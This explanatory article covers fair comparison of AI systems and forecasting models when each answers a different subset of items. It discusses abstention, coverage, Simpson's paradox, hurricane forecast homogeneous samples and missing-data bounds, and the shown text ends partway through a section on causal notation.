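# Comparing AI systems fairly when they answer different subsets of questions

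## What a score means when some answers are missing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure AI systems. Each system usually gets one score, the percentage of questions it got right, and a leaderboard ranks systems publicly by these scores. This works well when every system has answered every question. In practice, one model may reply "I don't know" to a fifth of them, another may run out of time on the long ones, and another may have been released before half of the questions existed. Each score then covers a different set of questions. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a gap between two of them reflects the systems' abilities or the questions included in each average, and the weaker system may even rank higher.

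Weather forecasters, exam boards and survey statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

### The response matrix and its blanks

A response matrix has a row for each system and a column for each item, where an item is one question, task or forecast case on which a system can earn a score. Each cell holds either a score or a blank. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and NA where nobody evaluated the system on the item. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a blank, and fit their statistical model of ability to the filled cells only. Both notations distinguish a blank from a wrong answer, which a leaderboard percentage generally does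 not. One matrix that Qu and colleagues analyse has 2,211 models and 12,032 questions, or more than 26 million cells.

Blanks have several causes:

- The system abstains. It says "I don't know" or declines to commit itself, so an abstention is a blank that the system chose. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test made of short factual questions, found that o1-mini and o1-preview, models that spend longer reasoning, did this more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o.
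- The run fails. The system hits a time limit, the software around it crashes, or the provider's server returns an error.
- A safeguard blocks the request. Some developers place a filter in front of the model to stop questions on, for example, biology or hacking. When the evaluation company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, substitute models had to help on 195 of the 262 tasks in one benchmark, SRE Bench, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).
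- Nobody ran the system on the task, because of cost, access or policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the earlier Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's terms would have let it retain the puzzles for 30 days, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported.
- The item is newer than the system. A forecasting question that someone writes in May has no entry for a system that its developer withdrew in April.

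The reason an answer is missing matters because it can be related to the score the answer would have received. A model that abstains when it is unsure would probably have done badly on the items it skipped, whereas random server faults are unrelated to difficulty. Time-outs fall in between, since long tasks are often hard.

### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

A system's coverage is the share of all items that it answered. (*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* uses the word for the share of filled cells in the whole matrix, which is a property of the data set and not of any one system.) Selective accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items answered. Whole-set accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all items, so that a blank counts as wrong. One equation ties them together:

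whole-set accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy

A system can raise its selective accuracy by withholding the answers it is most likely to get wrong, but withholding answers can never raise its whole-set accuracy.

The Brier score is the standard measure for a system that gives probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

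The two accuracies can differ widely. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while its older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini is slightly ahead on whole-set accuracy, at 24% against 22%, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead on selective accuracy, at about 46% against 24%. Leaderboards usually show whole-set accuracy because most of them grade an abstention as an incorrect answer, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

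Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* why no single score over all the questions can be neutral about what a blank is worth. Any such score has to value an abstention relative to a right answer and a wrong one. Overall accuracy counts it the same as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, counts it the same as a right one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. Selective accuracy avoids this valuation by leaving abstentions out, but then it doesn't reflect the loss of coverage.

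Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. One model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

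### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. System A answers all of them. System B answers all the easy items but only 10 of the hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All answered items | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Whole-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 70 of 100 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| System B | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 54 of 70 | 70% | 77.1% | 54% |

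B's selective accuracy is seven points higher than A's, even though every item is either easy or hard and A does better on both kinds.

The arithmetic behind this is a matter of weights. Each system's selective accuracy is an average of its success rates on easy and hard items, weighted by how many of each it answered:

A: (60/100 × 90%) + (40/100 × 40%) = 70%

B: (60/70 × 85%) + (10/70 × 30%) = 77.1%

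A has the higher success rate on both types of item, but B scores higher overall because easy items make up 86% of its answers and only 60% of A's.

This pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which one party does better in every subgroup but worse in the total. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth gave it that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward H. Simpson. The 2021 paper traces the paradox to a disparity between two ways of computing the same metric, averaging and aggregating. In the example, A leads by 65% to 57.5% if one averages each system's two success rates, but B leads by 77.1% to 70% if one pools the answers first.

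*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* also separates the surprise of seeing a reversal from the question of what to decide with such data. For the two systems here, the decision is fairly easy if the aim is to find the more capable one. The comparison within each type is the one to trust, because an item is easy or hard before either system sees it, and B's choice of what to answer cannot change that. In real evaluations, items seldom come with reliable difficulty labels, and an evaluator who sees only 70% and 77.1% has no sign that anything is wrong.

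The size of B's lead depends on how many hard items it skips, even if its ability stays the same. Suppose B kept getting 30% of hard items right however many it tried. If it answered 20 of them, it would score 57 of 80, or 71.3%, and still lead A. If it answered 30, it would score 60 of 90, or 66.7%, and A would lead. If it answered none, its selective accuracy would be highest, at 85%.

The distortion in B's score depends on which items it left blank, not only on how many. If its 30 blanks had been random, about 18 would have been on easy items and 12 on hard ones, and its selective accuracy would have been near 63%, which is also what its success rates imply for the full set. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* states that a plain average over the observed items is unbiased only if the matrix is complete or the blanks are completely random with respect to item difficulty. It concludes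 that neither condition holds in practice, so systems tested only on easy items receive inflated scores.

### What the comparison should estimate

A target quantity is exactly what a comparison should estimate. There is little need to state it when the data are complete, because the same average serves most purposes. But when some answers are missing, at least three possible targets differ from one another.

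An evaluator may want to know what a user receives. Someone who asks all 100 questions gets 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones from A, and 54 right answers, 16 wrong ones and 30 blanks from B. A user who can easily check answers does better with A. One who will act on every answer without checking may prefer B, which makes about half as many errors, though the choice depends on how heavily the scoring penalises a wrong answer.

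Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" with yet another denominator: wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions not attempted. On that measure A scores 100%, because it never leaves a question blank, and B scores 35%. The firm also reports accuracy, and one measure can improve while the other worsens. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded its highest accuracy yet, 67.2%, for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two models tied on the firm's combined index.

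What a user receives also depends on how they access the model and which settings they use. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had filters that screened each prompt. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Through the programming interface, flagged prompts were refused unless the customer had switched on the substitute. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how this affected the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI measured 93.18%, in second place, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, but the score was 55.56%, in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure. Each score is a reasonable description of what customers with a particular setting get, but neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one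 treats questions that never reached Fable 5 as failures.

The counterfactual score is the average a system would have had if it had been made to answer every item. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) motivates this score with a customer who can try the free versions of two image-recognition services. Each free version declines some images, and the paid versions decline none. The customer wants to know which paid version is better, which depends partly on the answers the free versions withheld.

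One of their experiments shows how poorly selective accuracy serves this customer. They gave one image classifier two confidence thresholds, so that one version answered only when its top probability reached 0.8 and the other when it reached 0.5. The underlying predictions and the counterfactual scores were identical, but the difference in threshold alone gave the cautious version 20 points less coverage and a selective score 0.06 higher (on a form of the Brier score in which higher is better).

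In the worked example, A's counterfactual score is 70%, since A has no blanks. B's is unknown. If B kept to its 30% rate for hard items on the 30 it skipped, it would reach 63%. To overtake A, it would need 17 of those 30, or 57%. That seems unlikely, but the data do not rule it out. Estimating or bounding the unseen scores takes assumptions about why the cells are blank. Sometimes an evaluator can avoid these assumptions by requiring an answer to every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested short-answer questions in two settings, one that allowed abstention and one that required a response. When allowed to abstain, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to avoid false statements did so on 55.2% of the questions in the factual test PopQA. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly. An evaluator who saw only the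 rise in selective accuracy might have concluded that the model had learned many more facts.

Forcing an answer is not always possible or informative. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that if a filter will block a question for every customer, the score without the filter measures a version of the model that the public cannot use.

A third target is which system does better on the items both answer. This requires no guesses about missing answers, and in the example it favours A, by 58 to 54 on the 70 shared items, if A gets its usual 40% of the ten shared hard items right. Evaluators at Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, made a similar comparison for Claude Fable 5. On the tasks it completed without a substitute, it passed 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5 at 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8 at 15.8%. Over all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 contributed, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and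 GPT-5.5 24.0%. A comparison on 70 items doesn't show how the two systems would do on the other 30, which are all hard in the example.

A gives more right answers and scores higher on the items both systems answered, while B is right more often when it does answer. A would probably also score higher if both systems had answered everything, but that conclusion rests on an assumption. An evaluator has to decide what to measure before choosing a method, because each method estimates a particular quantity, whether or not the evaluator intended it. Marking blanks as wrong estimates the number of right answers a user gets. Deleting every item that either system skipped estimates performance on the shared items. Filling the blanks with estimated scores estimates how each system would have done if it had answered everything. An evaluator who ran all of these on the worked example and picked one afterwards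 could declare either system the winner from the same 170 filled cells.

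## Comparing systems only on the cases they all answered

If two systems answered different items, an evaluator can discard every item that either of them skipped and average each system's scores over the rest. Any gap between the averages then can't come from one system having answered easier items. Weather forecasters call the items that every compared system answered a "homogeneous sample". The US National Hurricane Center compares its forecasting models this way, and in 2025 it included an AI model from Google DeepMind for the first time. The Center publishes the number of forecasts behind each average, so readers can see how the method affects the scores.

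### How the Hurricane Center builds the sample

While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", their final reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 km). In the response matrix, an item is one forecast cycle at one lead time, and the score in each cell is an error, so lower is better.

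Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's review of the 2025 season, call a comparison homogeneous if it tests every model on an identical set of forecast cycles, and they publish no other kind. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the cases. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for.
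2. Choose the models. A model enters only if it was available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every lead time.
3. At each lead time, keep only the cycles that all the chosen models covered, and average each model's errors over them.

The two-thirds threshold keeps the sample large. Without it, a model that ran for a tenth of the season would cut the sample to a tenth for every other model.

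The Center also fills some blanks before it counts them. Many physics-based models finish too late for the forecaster to use. In the cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC, for instance, the main US global model finishes at about 16:00, an hour after the official forecast goes out. The Center therefore takes the model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's observed position at 12:00, and uses the result as the model's forecast. It accepts runs up to 12 hours old.

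An earlier web page, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification* (2012), includes a comparison that the rule excludes. One chart on the page tracks model errors from 1994 on homogeneous samples, while another goes back to 1970 and mixes models that covered different cases. The Center warns that comparing errors directly in the longer chart can lead to wrong conclusions about which model is better, and offers it only as a rough guide to the trend over the decades. Even the trend needs care, because the 1970s and 1980s had fewer storms, and many of them were at higher latitudes, where forecast errors are generally larger.

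### The 2025 season

The 2025 Atlantic comparison covers the official forecast, twelve models and a simple statistical baseline. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for the official forecast, DeepMind's model and the baseline. DeepMind's entry is an ensemble mean, the average of many slightly different runs of the same model.

| Lead time | Official forecast, all its cases | Official forecast, shared cases | DeepMind, shared cases | Baseline, shared cases | Number of shared cases |
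|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 32.6 (191 cases) | 31.1 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 170 |
| 48 hours | 53.4 (148 cases) | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 135 |
| 72 hours | 85.2 (111 cases) | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 103 |
| 96 hours | 110.5 (83 cases) | 113.9 | 111.7 | 377.2 | 78 |
| 120 hours | 162.0 (64 cases) | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 59 |

On the shared cases, DeepMind's model had a lower error than the official forecast at every lead time up to 96 hours. At 72 hours its error was 18% lower (66.5 against 81.4, on 103 forecasts). Its advantage had almost disappeared by 96 hours, and at 120 hours the official forecast had the lower error (168.5 against 173.1, on 59 forecasts).

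The 120-hour result is weak evidence of any difference, even though every system was scored on the same storms. Its 59 forecasts come from at most eleven named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. *One2N* (2026), which compares three AI weather models on 84 storms from 2023, allows for this in a standard way. It draws 2,000 random resamples of whole storms rather than single forecasts, recomputes the median error each time, and takes a 95% confidence interval from the results.

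DeepMind's model was not available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two storms in the Atlantic and the first five in the eastern Pacific. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did better still, with an error of 87.3 nautical miles at 120 hours against 111.9 for the official forecast, on 49 shared cases. Including DeepMind's model had removed five storms from every other model's results, so Cangialosi and colleagues also ran the eastern Pacific comparison without it. They found no notable difference in how the official forecast did relative to the other models. That is reassuring about the ranking of the models available from the start, but it doesn't show how DeepMind's model would have done on the five storms it missed.

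The ranking also covers only the systems in the comparison. In 2026 DeepMind's model was ahead again, beating the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days in verification data that James Franklin, a former Center branch chief, compiled up to 6 September. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the season's preliminary figures still had the model ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans by mid-October. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), a Miami television station's article, describes the model as better than all other publicly available guidance, but Franklin's numbers include neither the European physics-based model nor its AI counterpart. In the 2025 Atlantic comparison, the European physics-based model was the closest single model to DeepMind's at 120 hours,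 with 174.5 against DeepMind's 173.1.

### How far the choice of cases moves a score

The table above shows the official forecast's error on all of its cases and on the shared ones. The forecasts are the same in both columns, so any difference comes from the cases alone. Restricting the comparison to shared cases lowers the error at 72 hours, from 85.2 on 111 cases to 81.4 on 103, but raises it at 120 hours, from 162.0 on 64 cases to 168.5 on 59.

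Subtracting the total error on the shared cases from the total on all cases gives the error on the cases that dropped out. At 72 hours the official forecast's total error was about 9,457 nautical miles over 111 cases (111 × 85.2) and about 8,384 over the shared 103. The eight lost cases therefore account for about 1,073, or 134 each, far above average. The five lost cases at 120 hours averaged about 85, far below the average at that range. In the eastern Pacific, the 18 cases lost at 120 hours averaged about 68, and the official forecast's average error rose from 100.2 to 111.9 without them. In each instance the lost cases were a small share of the total, but they differed enough from the rest to move the average.

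Shifts of this size can change whether a forecaster meets its target. The Center's government performance target for 48-hour Atlantic track error was 52 nautical miles in 2025. Its error over all its cases was 53.4, which narrowly missed the target. Its error on the shared cases was 49.2, which would have met it.

Comparing averages taken over different cases can also show a lead where none exists. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, the official forecast and DeepMind's model both had an average wind speed error of 14.6 knots on the 104 cases they shared. The official forecast's average over all 111 of its cases was 15.8 knots, so comparing that figure with DeepMind's 14.6 would make the AI model look better. In the eastern Pacific, the same mistake would understate DeepMind's lead. Its 120-hour track error was almost 25 nautical miles lower than the official forecast's on the shared cases, but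 comparing its 87.3 with the official forecast's full-season 100.2 would suggest a lead of only 13.

### Skill against a simple baseline

A homogeneous sample is no help when there are no shared cases at all. No storm from 2025 also occurred in 2020, so nobody can compare the forecasts of the two years on the same storms. Bhatia and Nolan (2016), in *Tropical Cyclone Intensity Model Improvement*, put the problem as a question in their subtitle, "Better Models or Easier Forecasts?" Hurricane forecasters deal with it by measuring how much better a forecast is than a simple method applied to the same storms. They call this skill:

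skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks is a statistical model called CLIPER5. It uses climatology (how past storms have behaved) and persistence (how this storm is moving now), but has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. If its errors are low in some year, that year's storms were probably easy to forecast. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for wind speed.

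Atlantic wind-speed forecasts in 2025 show why this matters, because the official forecast's skill rose even though its error grew. Its 120-hour error was 20.4 knots, 50% above its 2020–2024 average, but the baseline's error was 90% above its own average. The official forecast's skill relative to the baseline therefore rose from 32% to 46%. The season was unusually hard to forecast, with three Category 5 hurricanes and many episodes of rapid strengthening.

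Within a homogeneous sample, ranking systems by skill gives the same order as ranking them by error, because the baseline error is the same for every system. Skill is useful for comparing scores across different sets of cases, though its value depends on how well the baseline tracks difficulty. Some critics have argued that CLIPER5 does this poorly and that an average of several good models would be a better baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished Center study of 1990–2009 in response. In that study, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the official track error at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For wind speed, the baseline explained 50% to 69% at all lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines are suitable, though imperfect, over a season or longer, and probably less useful for small samples such as a single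 storm.

The cases that dropped out of the 2025 comparison support this caution. On the eight Atlantic cases lost at 72 hours, the baseline's error was about 295 nautical miles, almost exactly its average, so by that measure they were ordinary cases. The official forecast did much worse than usual on them. On the five lost at 120 hours, the baseline's error was about 553 nautical miles, well above its average of 439, but the official forecast did unusually well. The baseline's error didn't predict how the official forecast would do in either set. Blake, Cangialosi and Penny (2016), in *Is NHC Intensity Forecast Skill Increasing?*, give a general reason why a baseline can mislead. The wind-speed baseline uses only the date and the storm's recent position, motion and strength. It can do badly on a storm that behaves unusually for its place and season, even if that storm isn't hard to forecast,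 and this makes every other forecast look more skilful than it was.

A good system can also serve as a reference for how hard the cases are. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares two AI weather models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. One of its scores covers 125 storms from 2021–2023, but the score for storm track covers only 106 of them. To check whether the mix of storms drove the results, the researchers averaged each score within groups by storm strength, ocean and year. The AI models' scores mostly rose and fell with the ensemble's, so the variation probably reflected the storms and not the models. The one clear exception was the track score grouped by storm strength. The track score is the one with missing storms, but nothing shows that they caused the exception.

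In an AI benchmark, the equivalent would be a cheap reference model that the evaluator has run on every item. More elaborate methods estimate each item's difficulty from all the systems' answers.

### What the shared set costs

Adding a system to the comparison can shrink the set of questions that every system answered, but can never enlarge it. Two systems that each answer two-thirds of the questions may share as few as one-third, and adding a third system with the same coverage may leave no questions in common. In general, k systems that each answer a share c of the questions have at least a share 1 − k(1 − c) in common, so no overlap is guaranteed once that value reaches zero. If unanswered questions were random and independent across systems, the expected shared fraction would be c^k. Twelve systems that each answered 95% of the questions would then share about 54%.

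The 2025 hurricane samples were much larger than the worst case. At 12 hours, the shared set contained 193 of the official forecast's 215 cases in the Atlantic and 180 of 262, or 69%, in the eastern Pacific. The eastern Pacific share was only slightly above the two-thirds threshold, so a model that began service somewhat later might have been dropped from the table. The choice of threshold is a compromise between keeping cases and keeping systems. The number of seasons involves the same trade-off. The Center also publishes a 2023–2025 comparison, which covers far more forecasts but cannot include DeepMind's model because forecasters first used it in 2025.

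The set also shrinks with lead time, as storms die out or leave the tropics. In the 2025 Atlantic comparison it fell from 193 cases at 12 hours to 59 at 120 hours, so a curve of error against lead time connects averages over different sets of storms. A study at a 2016 hurricane conference examined whether this could explain why average wind-speed errors level off after about 60 hours, while average track errors grow more or less steadily out to 120 hours. The researchers recomputed the errors using only forecasts for which every model had a verifiable value at every lead time. If the levelling-off disappeared on this matched sample, the change in cases would have produced it; otherwise, the cause would lie in the forecasts or the storms themselves. This method limits every lead time to the cases left at the longest one, which in the 2025 Atlantic season would be at most 59.

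Which items are in the shared set usually matters more than how many there are. Storms that last five days are not typical. The Center's track errors also tend to be smaller for stronger storms, so a sample that favours strong ones will make every model look better. Some cases are missing for every system because the outcome itself rules them out. In *Verification of Deterministic Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts*, Moskaitis compared four systems for forecasting wind speed in the Atlantic between 2001 and 2005, using only cases where all four forecasts and an observation existed. He notes that a forecast of 50 knots for a storm that has since dissipated has no meaningful error in knots, so such cases drop out of the average. The average therefore doesn't penalize a system that habitually forecasts survival for storms that dissipate. He suggests instead measuring how much information a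 forecast gives about the outcome, which can count dissipation as a possible outcome.

A more serious problem arises if a system's own failures determine which items it answers. An AI weather model predicts pressure, wind and temperature over the whole globe, and tracking software then looks for a hurricane in the result. If the predicted storm is too weak, the software finds nothing and the cell is blank. *One2N* compares only the cases where the software found the storm in all three models, and states that the reported errors are conditional on that. If one model lost track of the most difficult storms, those storms would be dropped from every model's average, and its rivals would get no credit for following them.

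Two recent benchmarks handle this by filling the gaps. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) reports results under two protocols. If a model has no storm at some lead time, the "fair" protocol substitutes a forecast that the storm stayed where it started, at its starting strength. The "raw" protocol scores only the storms that the model produced. *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for tropical cyclone forecasts, uses the same substitute in its main results to avoid limiting the comparison to storms that every model predicted. For a fair comparison, the Hurricane Center drops any case that at least one model missed, whereas these benchmarks keep the case and penalize the model for missing it.

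The two rules can produce different winners. In *TCBench*, the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, had the smallest track errors beyond 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues attribute this largely to AIFS producing a storm track at more time steps, so its average included the poor substitute forecast less often. A forecaster who needs a track for every storm would want that to count, but the resulting average is a poor guide to which model places a storm more accurately when both have found it, which is what a homogeneous sample measures.

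The problem is most acute with language models that abstain. Suppose that models P and Q would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all, and that their mistakes are unrelated. P answers everything. Q withholds 30 answers, and because it has some sense of when it is unsure, 24 of those would have been wrong and only 6 right. Q therefore gets 54 of its 70 answers right, or 77%, while P gets about 42 of the same 70 right, or 60%. The homogeneous sample shows a 17-point gap between two equally knowledgeable models because Q selected the questions by its own chance of success, not by their general difficulty. In practice the gap would be smaller, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. It disappears if the two systems make identical predictions. For example, Choe and colleagues ran one classifier with two confidence thresholds, and the two versions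 would tie exactly on the images both answered.

Hurricane forecasters can mostly ignore this danger in their own comparisons. DeepMind's model missed the first storms of 2025 because it was not yet available, not because those storms looked difficult. A shared set is most trustworthy when the reasons for missing answers are unrelated to how the system would have scored.

### The method on the worked example

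In the worked example, the homogeneous sample is the 70 items that System B answered. If System A gets its usual 40% of the ten shared hard items right, it answers 58 of the 70 correctly (82.9%) and B answers 54 (77.1%), even though B had higher selective accuracy.

The assumption about A's 40% matters little here. A would tie with B at 54 if it got none of the ten shared hard items right, and would score 64 if it got all ten right. In a real evaluation, no assumption is needed because the response matrix records A's score on each of those items.

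This comparison estimates only which system does better on the shared items. It leaves out the 12 hard questions that A would have got right and B left blank, so it doesn't measure what a user receives. It doesn't estimate the counterfactual scores either, because the shared set has few hard items, where the two systems may differ most. If B chose its ten hard items because its confidence in them was high, its 30% success rate on them also overstates how well it would do on the other thirty.

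Now suppose that a third system, C, ran only on the 30 hard items that B skipped. A answered all 100 items, B answered 70 and C answered 30, but no item has an answer from all three, so the homogeneous sample is empty. The Hurricane Center's threshold would remove C, which answered fewer than two-thirds of the items, and restore the 70-item comparison of A and B. C would then have no score, although an evaluator could compare it directly with A on 30 items. Comparing the systems two at a time would use those items.

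## Why answers are missing, and what can be inferred about them

In the worked example, the homogeneous sample leaves out the 30 hard items that B skipped. An evaluator who wants each system's counterfactual score on all 100 items has to infer something about the missing answers, and how much they can infer depends on why the answers are missing.

### Rubin's three cases

The standard classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits him with the three categories now in use:

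- Missing completely at random. Every cell has the same chance of being blank. A provider's server that drops one request in twenty, whatever the request contains, leaves blanks like this. The answered items are then a random sample of all the items, so selective accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the full score, and the evaluator loses only precision.
- Missing at random. The chance of a blank depends on something the evaluator has recorded about the item, but not on the unseen score once that is known. Suppose a system is expensive, so the evaluator runs it on every easy task and on a quarter of the hard ones, chosen by lottery. Its plain average will be too high because it attempted few hard tasks. But the hard tasks it did attempt are a fair sample of hard tasks, so the evaluator can average within each group and reweight.
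- Missing not at random. The chance of a blank depends on the unseen score even among items that look the same on record. A model that abstains when it doubts its answer will, among equally hard questions, tend to withhold the answers it would have got wrong. Both the plain average and the reweighted one are then biased, and the filled cells don't show by how much.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because answers missing in this way can still follow a strong pattern, as long as the pattern depends only on features the evaluator knows. If long tasks time out more often, the lost answers may be missing at random for an evaluator who has recorded each task's length, and missing not at random for one who hasn't.

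Abstentions are the hardest missing answers to classify. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first made it choose an option and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The first-round probability predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs. Difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction once they had taken the probability into account.

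When two questions were equally difficult, GPT-4o was more likely to skip the one it was less sure about, and it was also more often wrong when it was less sure. If the evaluator has recorded only difficulty, blanks like these are missing not at random.

### What the data show without assumptions

An evaluator who knows nothing about why cells are blank can still say something about the full score. Accuracy on all items is a weighted average of two success rates, one for the answered items and one for the blanks:

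accuracy on all items = (accuracy on answered items × share answered) + (accuracy on blanks × share blank)

B's accuracy on all 100 items is 77.1% × 0.70 + q × 0.30, or 54% + 0.30q, where q is the unknown success rate on the 30 blanks. Since q is between 0 and 100%, B's accuracy is between 54% and 84%. A scored 70%, so B could be anywhere from 16 points behind to 14 points ahead, and the data alone don't show which system is better.

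The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds in the same way and points out that their width always equals the share of outcomes that are missing. A larger benchmark doesn't narrow them, because B would leave some of the new items blank too. If B skipped 30% of 100,000 items, its bounds would still be 30 points apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem, as distinct from sampling error, which more data reduces.

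The lower bound equals whole-set accuracy, so a leaderboard that marks every blank as wrong reports the worst case for each system that abstains and the exact score for each system that answers every question.

The method works for any score with a fixed range. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.10 on the 70% of questions it answered has a full-set score between 0.07 and 0.37. The method fails for scores without a limit, such as a hurricane track error in nautical miles, because a single missing forecast could be wrong by any distance.

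The bounds are often too wide to be useful. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and its bounds run from 22% to 74%. o4-mini abstained on 1%, and its bounds run from 24% to 25%. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954. Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

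Manski argues that researchers should accept a wide interval when the data support nothing narrower, because narrowing it requires assumptions. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A wide interval need not prevent a decision. One rule Manski recommends is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss from being wrong. Choosing A would lose at most 14 points, if B's true score is 84%, and choosing B would lose at most 16, if B's true score is 54%. The rule therefore narrowly favours A.

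Some assumptions narrow the interval without reducing it to a single value. Suppose two laboratories test B on separate random samples from the same pool of questions, and their runs fail on different questions. The first laboratory gets bounds of 54% to 84%, and the second gets 40% to 66%. If B's true accuracy is the same in both tests, it must lie in both intervals, and so between 54% and 66%. That would put B below A's 70%, which the first laboratory's results alone could not show.

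### Reweighting by difficulty

A much stronger assumption is that blanks resemble answered items of the same difficulty. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the formula that follows from it. The evaluator takes the success rate on the answered items in each group and weights it by the group's share of all the items:

B: (60/100 × 85%) + (40/100 × 30%) = 51% + 12% = 63%

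Both systems' success rates now carry the same weights, so the Simpson's paradox disappears and A leads by 70% to 63%.

The estimate is fragile because B's rate on hard items comes from only ten answers, three of them right. If B had got five right, the formula would give 71% and B would lead. The data can also never contradict the assumption, as Manski notes, because the assumption is about the success rate on blanks and the response matrix contains nothing about that rate.

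Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption favors systems that abstain, because among equally difficult questions a model tends to skip the ones it is less sure about. A weaker assumption is that B would do no better on the hard items it skipped than on the hard items it answered. B would then get at most 30% of the 30 blanks right, so its accuracy on all 100 items would be between 54% and 63%. That would put A ahead without an exact estimate of B's score, though this conclusion depends on the 30% figure, which comes from ten answers.

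### Abstentions as missing predictions

Real items differ in many more ways than easy and hard. Choe and colleagues use more general tools from causal inference, which treat each abstention as a prediction that exists but that the evaluator didn't see. They describe an abstaining classifier as a pair of functions. One makes a prediction for every input X, and the other, π(X), gives the probability that the classifier will withhold it. Let S be the score of the prediction, whether or not anyone sees it, and let R be 1 if the classifier abstains and 0 if it answers. The counterfactual score is the average of S over all inputs:

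ψ = E[S]

In the same notation, selective accuracy is the average of S over the inputs with R = 0.

Observed data determine ψ under two conditions. The first is that scores are missing at random, meaning that the score S is independent of the decision R given the input X. Mealli and Rubin (2015) point out in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* that missingness at random is not, in general, a statement about conditional independence, but the independence version is the one that matters for abstaining classifiers.

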